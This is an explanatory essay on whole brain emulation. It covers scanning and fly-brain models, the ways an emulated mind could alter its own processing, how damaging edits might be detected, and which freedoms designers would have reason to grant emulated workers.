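# Self-direction and governance of whole brain emulations

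## What a whole brain emulation is and who could control one

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a mind as software. A laboratory would scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a computer model, and run the model so that it goes through the same internal steps as the brain did. If the copy were good enough, it would remember what the scanned person remembered and act much as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or any other mammal's. Writers have still argued about how far such a mind could rework its own processing to suit a task, how much freedom its builders would leave it, and who ought to make the final decisions. In these arguments, it is easy to confuse what is technically possible with what builders would probably do or what they ought to do.

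The usual definition of a whole brain emulation goes back to *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) proposed scanning the structure of a particular brain and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They borrowed the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator program reproduces an old machine by imitating its inner workings. In their usage, an emulation mimics a system's internal causal dynamics, at some suitable level of description, whereas a simulation mimics its outward results.

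Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally. Suppose a system has a state x that changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is its input, and produces the output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state give nearly the same outputs. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Taken strictly, this definition would rule out emulating brains, because they very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which even tiny differences in the starting state lead to large differences later. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation then does something that the original (the person whose brain was scanned)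 might well have done.

The roadmap divides the work into scanning the brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds an earlier stage, recording the brain's activity while the person is alive, because wiring alone does not determine how the neurons behave. After death, technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image every section, usually with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. Modellers then give each neuron an equation and each connection a strength, tune these until the model reproduces the recorded activity, and test it on recordings not used for tuning. Finally, they connect the model to a simulated body and surroundings or to a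 robot. Present scanning methods destroy the brain, so the original person could not speak for the emulation or disagree with it.

How much detail the model must include is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from high-level mental modules down to quantum interactions. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons whose synapses change state. Level 5 adds ion channels, voltages and modulation, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, the consensus was levels 4 to 6, though two participants thought the first emulations might need detail down to protein complexes. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible unless there is some level below which finer details stop mattering to the larger dynamics.

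The level also determines what can be adjusted. A bare level 4 model has connection strengths but no variable for dopamine concentration, so dopamine can't be turned up directly until somebody adds one. On Sandberg and Bostrom's account, a complete enough inventory of parts, with the local rules by which the parts affect one another, could let builders produce a working mind without anyone understanding how it thinks. An engineer might be able to overwrite any synapse in an emulation without knowing which ones to change, and so might the emulation if it had access to its own files.

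### What does not count as an emulation

A chatbot can sound like a particular person without being an emulation of that person. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well, but the diary contains far too little information to specify the diarist's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

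The phrase "digital twin" causes more confusion because people use it for several things. In medicine it generally means a model that researchers fit to a patient's measurements to predict, for example, how the patient will respond to a treatment. Stanford University is planning a digital twin of the human brain, The Transmitter reported in *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The team intends to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people. Such imaging cannot resolve single neurons, so the model would not contain the wiring of anyone's brain, though it might still predict brain activity usefully.

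An AI system is also not an emulation just because its designers borrowed ideas from neuroscience. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping muscle. Language models may match human performance, but they have a different architecture and are not copied from any particular brain.

### What software form adds to a mind

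An emulation would be a set of files and a running process, and its host, whoever controls the hardware, could manage it like any other program. Copying is the feature with the largest economic consequences, which Sandberg and Bostrom think could be immense. A firm with one trained emulated programmer could have a thousand within a day, all with the same skills and childhood memories. The copies would soon diverge, because different inputs, or noise alone, would change each one differently.

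The host could also pause an emulation for a year, and the emulation would experience no time passing. The host could save the emulation's state each evening and restore the last save if something went wrong. This rollback erases everything the emulation has experienced since the save, and the restored mind has no memory of the loss.

An emulation's speed depends on its hardware. If a host left an emulation alone for 8 hours overnight at 100 times human speed, it would spend 800 subjective hours, or about 33 days, alone.

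All of these are run-time settings that leave the modelled brain unchanged, whereas editing alters the model itself, anywhere from one chemical quantity to the wiring. Ordinary computing already provides the means to copy, pause and restore a program, but editing a mind well would require knowing what each part contributes, which a scan does not show.

### How far the work has got

Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. Researchers have made about ten maps of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and have also mapped the fruit-fly larva. A 2024 map of an adult female fly's brain covers 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In September 2026, Google Research and its partners announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date (*A connectomics milestone*). Zanichelli and colleagues reported that, as of September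 2025, several groups had imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish but were still correcting the tracings. The largest dense reconstruction of a mouse brain was then a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human reconstruction was also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

A map of the brain needs rules before it can compute anything. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, added them for the fly in a 2024 paper with Philip Shiu as first author. Each model neuron accumulates input, fires at a threshold and resets. The number of contacts between two cells sets the strength of their connection, and every neuron has the same threshold and time constants because nobody can measure them cell by cell. When the modellers stimulated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the network to the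 motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, as it does in the animal. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), a review of the field in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that 91% of the 164 predictions that experimenters could test held up. The predictions concern the start of feeding and the grooming of the antennae, so the figure doesn't measure how much of a fly the model captures.

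In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had joined a complete fly-brain emulation to a virtual body. Shiu, an author of the 2025 report, is now its head of engineering. The Decoder reported the claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company's video shows a fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and eats. Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited system than the announcement did. Events in the virtual world stimulate matching sensory neurons in the 2024 model. Every 15 milliseconds the software reads the activity of a handful of the thousand or more neurons that carry commands from brain to body, and passes it to controllers that engineers had already trained to imitate a fly's gait. The team chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should affect,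 for example, turning. The company called activity in the visual system somewhat "decorative", and learning, hunger and hormones were largely missing.

Critics focused on the connection between the brain model and the body. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, which itself promotes brain emulation, objected that the body's code produces the walking and the brain model acts as a switch. *The digital sphinx*, from Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington, made a similar point by experiment. The group connected a model of the worm's wiring to a fly's body and trained a network to translate between the two, and the fly walked. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* supported the warning but complained that the group had asserted without testing that a randomly wired network would do as well. One reviewer added that worm circuits also generate rhythms,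 so the success might not be meaningless. In *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

Because of the sphinx, the walking has little value as evidence. The evidence from the feeding and grooming pathways still stands, since the Berkeley group had checked them against living flies before anyone attached a body. As of mid-October 2026, Eon had no peer-reviewed paper on the integration, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука. Accounts of the method still conflict. According to The Transmitter's article, the company trained the link by reinforcement learning, whereas Eon describes settings that its engineers picked. The fly offers very little evidence either way about self-direction, because an animal model that hardly learns and has virtually no hunger is a long way from choosing how to process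 anything.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that scans of a human brain at synaptic resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). They put the cost of reconstruction in recent zebrafish projects at roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Costs are falling quickly, though. A 2023 estimate for the mouse was 17 years and billions of dollars for human proofreading, while *Building Brains on a Computer* now describes a path to a mouse map in about five years for $100 million.

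The scientific obstacles may be harder to overcome than the cost. No method records nearly all of a mammal's neurons at once, and physical limits make one unlikely soon, so modellers would have to infer each cell's behaviour from its structure, which they cannot yet do. They would also need working models of learning and of chemical modulation. Simulating enough neurons has proved easier. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed, for about five minutes of brain time. However, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, and their model had far too few synapses per neuron. The Asimov Press essay predicts a real human emulation in the next few decades, but this is one informed guess and assumes heavy investment.

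### Who could hold authority over an emulation

Suppose the technical problems were solved and an emulation of an accountant was at work. Several parties could claim a say over how she runs. The designer, who built her and set her initial state, decides which of her own files she can read or change. The host has the machine, so it can stop or copy her regardless of the contract. Her employer may press for more speed or fewer distractions even if it owns neither the model nor the hardware. A regulator has no direct access, but it can license hosts, inspect them and forbid certain edits. The person who was scanned has a claim as the source of her memories and perhaps as the same person. The emulation herself has to live with the result and may have the least power over it.

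One company might be designer, host and employer at once, which would remove most of the conflict between those roles and most of the checks on them. When different parties hold the roles, they can disagree over small things. For example, the accountant might want her anxiety lowered before an audit. Her employer and host might agree, but the designer may have locked the setting, and the terms that the original signed before her scan may forbid any change of temperament. Technical access determines who can make the change, but who is allowed to make it depends partly on law and partly on whether the emulation has moral status.

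A being has moral status if its interests count in their own right, so that it can be wronged. A laptop has no moral status, so someone who smashes one wrongs its owner. If an emulation also lacks moral status, deleting it or editing its wishes raises questions only about property and the people who rely on it. But if it has the same moral status as the person it came from, rolling it back to an earlier state takes away part of a life.

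Most of the dispute is about consciousness. Sandberg and Bostrom separate an emulation that behaves like a given person from one that has experiences of the same kind. The second requires that the same mental state can arise in different physical materials, which philosophers call multiple realizability. They suggest that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence for this thesis. That inference seems hasty, because a model that copies the causes of a person's speech will complain of pain whenever the person would have. We therefore cannot use its complaints to determine whether function is enough for feeling or whether feeling needs living tissue. Those who think function is enough reply that we also judge other people's feelings by their behavior. Their opponents answer that other people share our biology. No available experiment settles the matter, so people proposing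 research rules have had to start from that uncertainty.

Some philosophers instead base moral status on agency, which means having aims of one's own that others can frustrate. On that view, a faithful emulation of an adult would probably have moral status whether or not it has experiences. But moral status alone would not give the accountant authority over her own settings, since a child has moral status and her parents still decide about her surgery.

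## Ways an emulation could change its own information processing

A living brain constantly changes how it processes information. Someone reading a contract stops hearing the traffic, speeds up after the first fifty pages, and uses different brain regions to add figures and to recognise a colleague. A faithful emulation would do all this without needing anyone's permission. With the right access, it could also change things that no living person can change directly, such as its own speed or the wiring between its neurons.

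An emulation runs by a rule that turns each state of the modelled brain into the next. Depending on what somebody alters, and how, the possible changes fall into five kinds:

- Ordinary reconfiguration is whatever the rule does to the state by itself. It includes attention, practice, learning and the brain's own shifts between networks from task to task.
- A run-time setting, such as speed, copying, pausing or rollback, leaves the modelled brain as it was.
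- A parameter change overwrites a quantity in the modelled brain from outside, such as the strength of a chemical signal, and leaves the wiring alone.
- A structural change adds, removes or rewires parts of the modelled brain.
- A value change alters what the emulation wants or cares about, by any means at all.

Value changes are defined by their result, and the other kinds of change by their method, so one edit can be of two kinds. For example, turning down the chemical signal that makes company pleasant is a parameter change, and it is also a value change if the emulation stops wanting to see her friends.

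Suppose the emulated accountant receives 6,000 contracts at 10 p.m., and her employer wants every inconsistent clause flagged by 8 a.m. At 20 minutes per contract, the job would take 2,000 hours, but she has only ten hours to do it.

### What the brain already does to itself

Her brain would start adapting with the first contract. She would learn where each law firm puts its termination clauses and stop reading the boilerplate word by word. If practice cut her time per contract from 20 minutes to 15, the job would still take 1,500 hours.

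Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe how activity switches genes on and off in neurons, and how new synapses form while unused ones disappear. Practice therefore changes quantities in the brain and even its wiring, as an engineer's edit might, but the brain makes these changes by its own rule, in response to what the person is doing.

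To forbid ordinary reconfiguration, a designer would have to freeze the emulation's synapses. An emulated accountant would then resemble a patient with severe amnesia, reaching page 30 of a contract with no memory of the definitions on page 2. Shifts of attention are patterns of activity, so preventing them would require stopping the model. Questions about what an emulation may do to itself therefore start with run-time settings.

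An emulation can change how it processes information through ordinary experience, without any special access, and this can still go wrong. For example, an emulation that has read 3,000 nearly identical leases may skim the one that differs. It can unlearn the habit slowly, as anyone would, or the host can restore it to a state from before it acquired the habit.

### Running the same brain faster, or many times over

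The most obvious way for an emulation to meet a deadline is to run faster. The economist Robin Hanson, who has been forecasting an economy of emulations since *If Uploads Come First* (1994), guesses in *The Age of Em* (2016) that they might work 12 hours per subjective day. At that rate the accountant would need about 167 subjective days for 2,000 hours of reading, and a host could fit them into one night by running her at 400 times human speed. By the time she handed in her flags at eight in the morning, she would have experienced five and a half months.

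The host could instead make 200 copies at ordinary speed and give each one 30 contracts. The copies would finish by morning, and the host would then have to decide what to do with them. Hanson expects most emulations to be such short-lived copies, and he thinks they would regard their ending as something forgotten rather than as death. The copies might also do the job worse, because a single reader could notice that contract 12 contradicts contract 5,804, but two copies who each read only one of them could not.

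A host can reset an emulation's speed at any time, but this does not undo the five months the accountant has already experienced. Rolling her back to an earlier save would remove them from her memory. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save themselves at least every five subjective minutes, which at 400 times speed means a save every three-quarters of a second of real time. Her flags would be stored in an ordinary file outside her brain, so the employer could keep the work and erase her memory of the months she spent on it.

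Running at high speed for long periods could make an emulation obsolete sooner. At 300 such nights a year, the accountant would live through about 137 subjective years per calendar year. Hanson expects minds to become too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries, so the accountant might be obsolete in a little over two calendar years.

The host controls all of this and can delegate some of it, for instance by letting the emulation set her own speed while the host keeps the power to pause her.

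Some ways of gaining speed do affect the emulated brain, however. A digital simulation advances in small time steps, and doubling the length of each step roughly halves the computing. Linssen and Koene, of the Carboncopies Foundation, warn that overlong steps make neurons fire in artificial synchrony, an error that fades as the steps get shorter. A host can also save money by storing each number less precisely. The usual default is 64 bits, and some models use 8 or fewer. Such shortcuts change what the neurons do without changing the equations, so a host who promised only to adjust the speed could end up altering the mind.

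### Adjusting quantities in the brain

An emulated accountant who has worked on leases for forty subjective days will be bored. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala 2012) describes two remedies from earlier work by Carl Shulman. The host could save her state while she is rested and keen, then delete her when she tires and restart her from the save. This needs only run-time settings, but she loses whatever she learned after the save. Alternatively, someone could edit her brain state to remove the neural effects of boredom and fatigue, and she would keep what she had learned.

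Sotala suggests that an emulation might also imitate the effects of drugs. Linssen and Koene mention a gene called COMT, whose enzyme breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. Researchers have linked a common variant of the gene to better working memory, and more available dopamine seems to help. If the accountant's brain model is detailed enough to include dopamine, she could ask an engineer to halve the enzyme's activity overnight, in the hope of holding more cross-references in mind.

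Resetting the number takes an instant, but it doesn't undo the changes to her synapses from what she did in the meantime. If the edit made her less inclined to doubt herself, she has had five months' practice at not doubting, and only a rollback would remove the effects of that practice.

The edit could also easily make the work worse. Boredom is unpleasant, but some kind of unease probably makes a careful reader reread a clause that seemed fine the first time. An accountant who never felt it might finish early and flag half as many problems. A larger error in the edit could make her ill, since some leading explanations of psychosis involve too much dopamine in some parts of the brain or too little glutamate in others.

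Someone needs write access to the model itself. A host that stores the files in readable form has that access in practice, regardless of the contract. If the designer has encrypted or locked the files, the accountant and the host would both need the designer's cooperation.

### Adding parts

Sotala's more ambitious idea is that a mind could design new mental modules, each specialised for one kind of information. He argues that this would be more efficient, because many problems that are hopeless in their general form are manageable in special cases. A specialised method can exploit regularities that a general one has to ignore. He thinks a mind that could build a module for each task might eventually outperform biological minds in any field, even on equal hardware. The most important module to improve would be the one that designs modules.

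His example comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagined a "codic cortex" for perceiving computer code. The visual cortex lets us see a blue object as blue under yellow or red light, though the light reaching the eye differs. A codic cortex would let a programmer see just as immediately that two differently written programs are the same procedure. An equivalent for the accountant would make two clauses look alike whenever they impose the same obligation, however the lawyers had phrased them, and would make contradictions easy to notice.

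Sotala also considers whether emulations could share skills. To the extent that a skill is self-contained, one emulation could pass it to another, so an accountant's emulation could gain a lawyer's skill at reading contracts without the training. Nobody knows how far human skills are self-contained. A lawyer's sense that a clause is suspicious may depend on thirty years of memories spread across the whole cortex.

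Deleting the new part in the morning would not return the accountant to her earlier state, because her other circuits would have spent months learning to rely on it. Its removal could resemble a small stroke. While in place, the part might also send signals that the rest of her brain misread, making every near-duplicate clause feel like a threat, for example. The change would require access to the files, the designer's tools, and someone who understood both the new part and the circuits around it.

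Installing a replacement is much easier than designing one. Linssen and Koene point out that software could swap every neuron of one type for another variant from a library, region by region, while the emulation runs. Their purpose is to trade detail against computation as demands change. The same command could install a variant that nobody had tried in a whole brain.

### Changing what the emulation wants

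An employer might prefer an emulated accountant who loves contracts. Someone could try to produce one by adjusting an emulation's reward circuits, adding a part to its brain, or running many copies and keeping the one that had come to enjoy the job. Ordinary persuasion might also work. A brain doesn't store its values in a separate file, so nobody could protect what the emulation wants simply by locking a file.

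Sotala discusses wireheading, a failure in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it is not. An emulation grieving for dead friends might give itself the delusion that they were still alive. If the accountant asked for the satisfaction of a thorough check, a careless edit could give her that feeling without the check, and she could sign off 6,000 contracts that she had barely opened.

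She could technically reverse this edit, but she might no longer want to. Sotala warns that this can happen to minds that have wireheaded. Whether she is restored would then depend on someone else or on an instruction she left beforehand. An edit that avoids delusion can still weaken her pursuit of what she used to care about. Many small edits can also do this gradually, which is known as value drift.

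### Whether such edits would work

Most of the advantages Sotala lists, apart from faster hardware and copying, depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. He expects this to be harder for emulations than for artificial minds designed for the purpose. He also cites Richard Loosemore's argument that it may be impossible to calculate the behaviour of a whole mind from the behaviour of its parts. Improvement would then have to come from trial and error, which would be slower. Sotala describes doing this by making thousands or even millions of copies, modifying each one differently, testing them for a long time and deleting the failures. Whether it is permissible to treat copies this way is a separate moral question.

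Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic about editing human brains. He argues that natural selection tested each part only alongside the other parts as they were at the time, so each part depends on the others working normally. His example is Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which people are often talkative and unafraid of strangers but struggle with shapes and arithmetic. He draws on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's account, in which the frontal cortex is spared but regions at the back of the brain have shrunk, so frontal signals prevail more often than they should. If that is right, enlarging a healthy person's frontal cortex might have a similar effect. The account is open to dispute, since people with the syndrome may simply practise what they do well.

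The argument gets stronger as the edits accumulate. One change may work because the brain has some tolerance, but it uses up some of that tolerance, so the fifth change starts from a brain already outside its normal range. Yudkowsky adds that some forms of madness might take a long time to appear, so a quick trial on a copy would miss them. He thinks improvement is possible, but only for someone who could change one thing while adjusting the five things that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those.

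Evolutionary research gives the premise some independent support. Scientific American's *Evolution Did Not Snap the Brain Together like LEGOS* reports the view that executive control in the neocortex did not evolve as a plug-in separate from the cerebellum's movement functions, and includes comments from the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes. *Misbehaving Machines* (Shores, 2011) describes Todd Feinberg's related claim that recognising one's grandmother takes many layers of neurons working at once, with none in charge. Shores notes that if Feinberg is right, even copying a brain might require more understanding than the emulation roadmap assumes. But parts that evolved together can still tolerate some alteration. People function on coffee, on antidepressants and, in some cases, after having half their brain removed in childhood.

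Those examples show robustness to the kinds of change that people have survived, but an editor could make many other kinds. Some limits on the evolution of brains don't apply to software. A brain that used twice the energy might have caused its owner to starve, and a bigger head might have killed the mother at birth. Evolution also selected for reproduction, so it may have rejected changes that would help an accountant. Adding capacity or using more energy might therefore improve an emulation, though the new capacity would still have to work with the rest of the brain.

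Hanson takes a position between the two. He assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when emulation arrives, and that nobody could usefully reorganise an emulation "beyond a limited set of tweaks". Yet he also imagines a later stage at which 1,000 useful tweaks are available. The two statements are compatible if a tweak leaves the brain's basic organisation alone, and a thousand tweaks could still add up to a noticeably different worker. *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a 2016 mailing-list exchange between Hanson and Rafal Smigrodzki, uses a comparison to explain the pessimism about reorganisation. Someone who had dozens of tangled old financial programs only as machine code, without the source code that programmers wrote and could read, could run them all but would find it very hard to work out a clean general design from them.

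The options for self-modification therefore depend a good deal on how the first emulations are made. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* contrasts two cases. In one, engineers have a perfect copy that they cannot interpret, and random changes mostly break it. In the other, they built the emulation by working out how the brain functions, so they can modify it to make it more powerful, which the essay describes as extraordinarily dangerous. Sotala's modules belong to the second case and Hanson's tweaks largely to the first.

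The dispute is hardly about run-time settings. Among the real edits, those that imitate known drugs are the most promising, because doctors have decades of evidence about what the drugs do to people. New modules have no such evidence, and emulations would probably exist for a long time before anyone could add one safely.

### How many combinations would need testing

Simple arithmetic illustrates Yudkowsky's worry about accumulating edits. Suppose a designer gives the accountant 50 adjustable settings, each safe to change alone. Any two might still interact badly, and there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. Three might interact badly even if every pair among them is harmless, and there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 triples. These figures treat each setting as either changed or unchanged. If each can go up or down, there are 4,900 altered pairs and 156,800 altered triples to try.

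Copying lets the designer finish the tests sooner by running them in parallel, but it doesn't reduce the total subjective time they take. To catch slow-developing harm, the designer might watch one copy for a subjective year for each of the original 20,825 pairs and triples. At 400 times human speed, a subjective year takes about 22 hours, so with enough hardware the whole programme would finish in a day, though the copies would together live through 20,825 subjective years.

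The results would also be hard to interpret. If each trial has a one-in-twenty chance of looking harmful by chance alone, more than 1,000 harmless combinations would raise false alarms and need repeating. Software testers often save effort by changing many settings in every trial, so that one run covers many three-setting combinations. That helps less with a mind, because an emulated accountant with 25 altered settings may go wrong for reasons nobody can trace.

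Hanson's 1,000 tweaks would form 499,500 pairs. The tweaks in most combinations may not interact, and a designer with a good theory of the brain would know which combinations to skip. Without that theory, the safest policy would be to allow very few changes at a time.

### What researchers have done to a modelled fly

Researchers have already edited a modelled brain and checked the results against living animals. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, did this with the Berkeley fly model, which then contained about 127,400 neurons. To find which neurons make a fly extend its proboscis when it tastes sugar, they measured activity in MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis.

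The team first made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire at rates from 10 to 200 times per second and listed the 200 other neurons that responded most. They then activated each of the 200 in turn to see whether it could drive MN9. Finally, they stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons again and silenced the 200 one at a time, counting a neuron as necessary if MN9's firing fell by at least a fifth. Of the 200, 47 could drive MN9 alone, and 14 of those were also necessary.

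In the largest comparison with real flies, the group bred flies in which light could activate one chosen type of neuron, and tested 106 types this way. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted no effect for the other 95, but 4 of them had one. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. However, most neurons have no effect on the proboscis, so guessing "no effect" every time would have scored 87%. The model's success in finding 10 of the 14 types that had an effect is more informative. When Shiu and colleagues left this screen out of their overall score, the share of correct predictions fell from 91% to 84%.

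Silencing neurons gave similar results. Silencing five of the six types that the model predicted were necessary for a fly's response to water reduced that response. Of five types predicted to be unnecessary, silencing one affected the response. Earlier work had suggested that a poorly understood group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, attracts flies to low levels of salt. In the model, however, these neurons suppressed feeding, and when the team activated them in live flies, the flies extended the proboscis less.

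Two further experiments bear on editing. In the first, the group randomly shuffled the strengths of the model's connections while keeping the same overall spread of values. Sugar then activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 runs, compared with every run of the correct model, so keeping the overall statistics was not enough without the right arrangement. The second involved sensory neurons in the antennae that connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming but barely activate it. When the group silenced three inhibitory neurons together in the model, the signal got through. They had not yet tried this in a fly, but it shows how an edit at one point can release activity elsewhere.

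The model's failures involve background activity and chemistry. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so the model cannot show what happens when one neuron releases another from constant inhibition. Shiu and colleagues think this explains why it missed the effect of a cell type called Phantom. It also missed the role of a type called Usnea, which seems to act through neuropeptides, slow chemical messengers that the model leaves out. They expect poor predictions wherever such chemical modulation is extensive, and an accountant who wants less boredom or more dopamine is asking for changes of this kind.

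The researchers made all these changes, and the model had no access to its own settings. The experiments are therefore evidence that outsiders can often predict the effects of editing single neurons in two well-studied circuits.

### How to tell whether an edit has done damage

Linssen and Koene propose a large battery of tests to measure how closely an emulation matches the person it came from. They assume that emulation will work, and intend the tests mainly to help people choose between more and less detailed models. The same tests could also show how an edit has changed an emulation.

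Some of the tests would record how often the network's neurons fire, how the intervals between spikes vary, which groups fire together and how the network responds to a stimulus. Others would examine behaviour. In the N-back test, a person watches a stream of letters and responds whenever one matches the letter a set number of places earlier. In the Stroop test, the word "red" appears in green ink and the person has to name the ink's colour. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how quickly someone gives up a strategy after the feedback changes. Linssen and Koene would add questions about private memories and tests in the person's own field. The accountant's employer could slip 100 faulty clauses into the pile and count how many she finds.

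The battery measures how closely the emulation resembles the original, so a higher score is not always better. If the original was dyslexic, the emulation should be too. But when somebody edits the emulation on purpose, an intended improvement looks like an error. The designer would have to write down beforehand which scores the edit should change and by how much. If extra dopamine was supposed to improve the accountant's N-back score and she has also become reckless with money, the edit has done damage, even if she finds more faulty clauses.

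The comparison also needs a suitable baseline. Linssen and Koene expect the move from a biological body to software to change a person's needs and goals, so they suggest giving the first tests immediately after the transfer. Shores argues that a replica would diverge from its original over time anyway. For judging an edit, the best baseline is probably a set of unedited copies started from the same saved state. The spread of their scores would show how large a difference must be to suggest that the edit caused it.

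Even then, an easy test can miss damage. When Shiu and colleagues silenced single neurons in the fly model, the effect was generally greatest when the sugar signal was weak. A strong signal got through by other routes. Similarly, testers who gave the accountant only obvious contradictions might not discover that she had stopped noticing subtle ones.

Linssen and Koene accept that no standard battery of tests exists, that nobody can yet read the meaning of recorded spikes, and that even a comprehensive set of tests would be necessary but not sufficient. Changes in values are likely to be the hardest to detect, because many personality tests rely on self-reports. If an edit makes an accountant content, she will report that she is content. An unedited copy could ask her about the friends they both remember and might notice that she no longer cares about them, but no test would let the copy establish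 that its own wishes were the ones to keep.

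## How much agency designers would have reason to grant

An emulated accountant would start with only the permissions her designer had set, whatever she could technically do to herself. To predict those permissions, we need to ask what designers would gain and lose by granting them, and what they would grant may be far from what she deserves. A designer could grant some kinds of agency without others, so we can divide agency into six permissions: choosing how to do a task, choosing which tasks to do, refusing work or leaving, controlling one's copies, changing one's own processing, and owning oneself.

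Some familiar positions, from a tool to a person who owns herself, combine these permissions differently:

| Position | Method | Tasks | Refusing or leaving | Copies | Own processing | Self-ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Supervised worker | Yes | No | No | No | Speed at most | No |
| Ward | Yes | Some | Guardian decides | Guardian decides | Guardian decides | No |
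| Employee | Yes | By agreement | Yes | By contract | By contract | In part |
| Self-owning person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the law | Yes |

A ward is someone, such as a child, whose guardian must make decisions in her interest. The accountant would have little more freedom as a ward than as a supervised worker, but her guardian could stop an employer from making her work on leases for five subjective months in one night. As an employee she could leave, though her designer might keep some rights over the model, as a software firm does over a program it licenses to customers.

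### What each permission is worth to a designer

Designers gain most from letting an emulation choose its methods. If they could write down every step of checking a contract, ordinary software could follow the steps far more cheaply than an emulated accountant. She is useful because she notices problems that nobody told her to look for. Designers also benefit from giving her some choice of tasks, for the same reason. If one law firm's leases turn out to be full of errors, she is probably the best judge of whether to read the rest of that firm's leases first. Her employer would still want her to choose among its own tasks rather than pursue unrelated interests.

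An emulation's refusals mostly hurt her employer, but auditing is an exception. Investors trust an auditor's signature because she could have withheld it. If an employer can reset an emulated auditor to an earlier state and ask again until she signs, investors learn nothing from her signature. A firm that sells her judgement to outsiders therefore has a commercial reason to let her refuse to certify accounts, and to let an independent inspector confirm that nobody reset her. This reason does not extend to other refusals, such as refusing to work on Sundays.

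A right to leave would cost more, because it affects pay. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in a post for Econlib (2016) that a worker's credible threat to quit strongly affects who gets the gains from her work. An emulation's threat is credible only if another host would run her. Copying makes a single resignation less disruptive, because the host can start another copy from the last save and lose perhaps a day's work. But a thousand copies of one accountant share a temperament and most of their reasons, so whatever persuades one to quit may persuade all of them in the same week.

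Designers would be most reluctant to give up control over copying, because a firm that sells emulated labour is selling copies. An emulated accountant who could veto being copied could cut off the firm's whole supply. Hanson thinks emulations with such a veto would feel more ownership of their existence, which might improve morale, but it would be safer for a firm to ask the original person to sign away the veto before the scan.

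Self-modification is unattractive to designers for a different reason, because customers pay for a worker whose behaviour has been tested, and an edit would leave her untested. If the designer wanted the benefits of an edit, it could try the edit on a few copies, keep the version that did best and sell it with the settings locked. The accountant would then have a modified mind without having had any say in it. Letting her set her own speed within a budget is a low-risk exception, since it doesn't change the tested brain.

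Even if emulations were allowed to modify themselves, competition could leave them little choice about whether to do so. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes his suggestion that artificial minds may eventually outsource many parts of their thinking and become less distinct as individuals. An emulated accountant whose wage barely covered her hardware might have to install the same module as her rivals, even if she disliked its effect on her.

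Given these incentives, most emulated workers would be supervised but have some discretion over their tasks. In a few professions, they would also have a protected right to refuse.

### Hanson's forecast

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* is the most detailed forecast of an emulation economy ("em" is his word for an emulation). In its *Introduction*, he says he is mainly trying to foresee what will happen, rather than what should. He assumes that emulations will arrive within about a century, before any other kind of AI can replace human workers wholesale, and that markets will be competitive and lightly regulated. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), he puts the chance that his analysis is useful at 30% if his assumptions hold and 10% overall.

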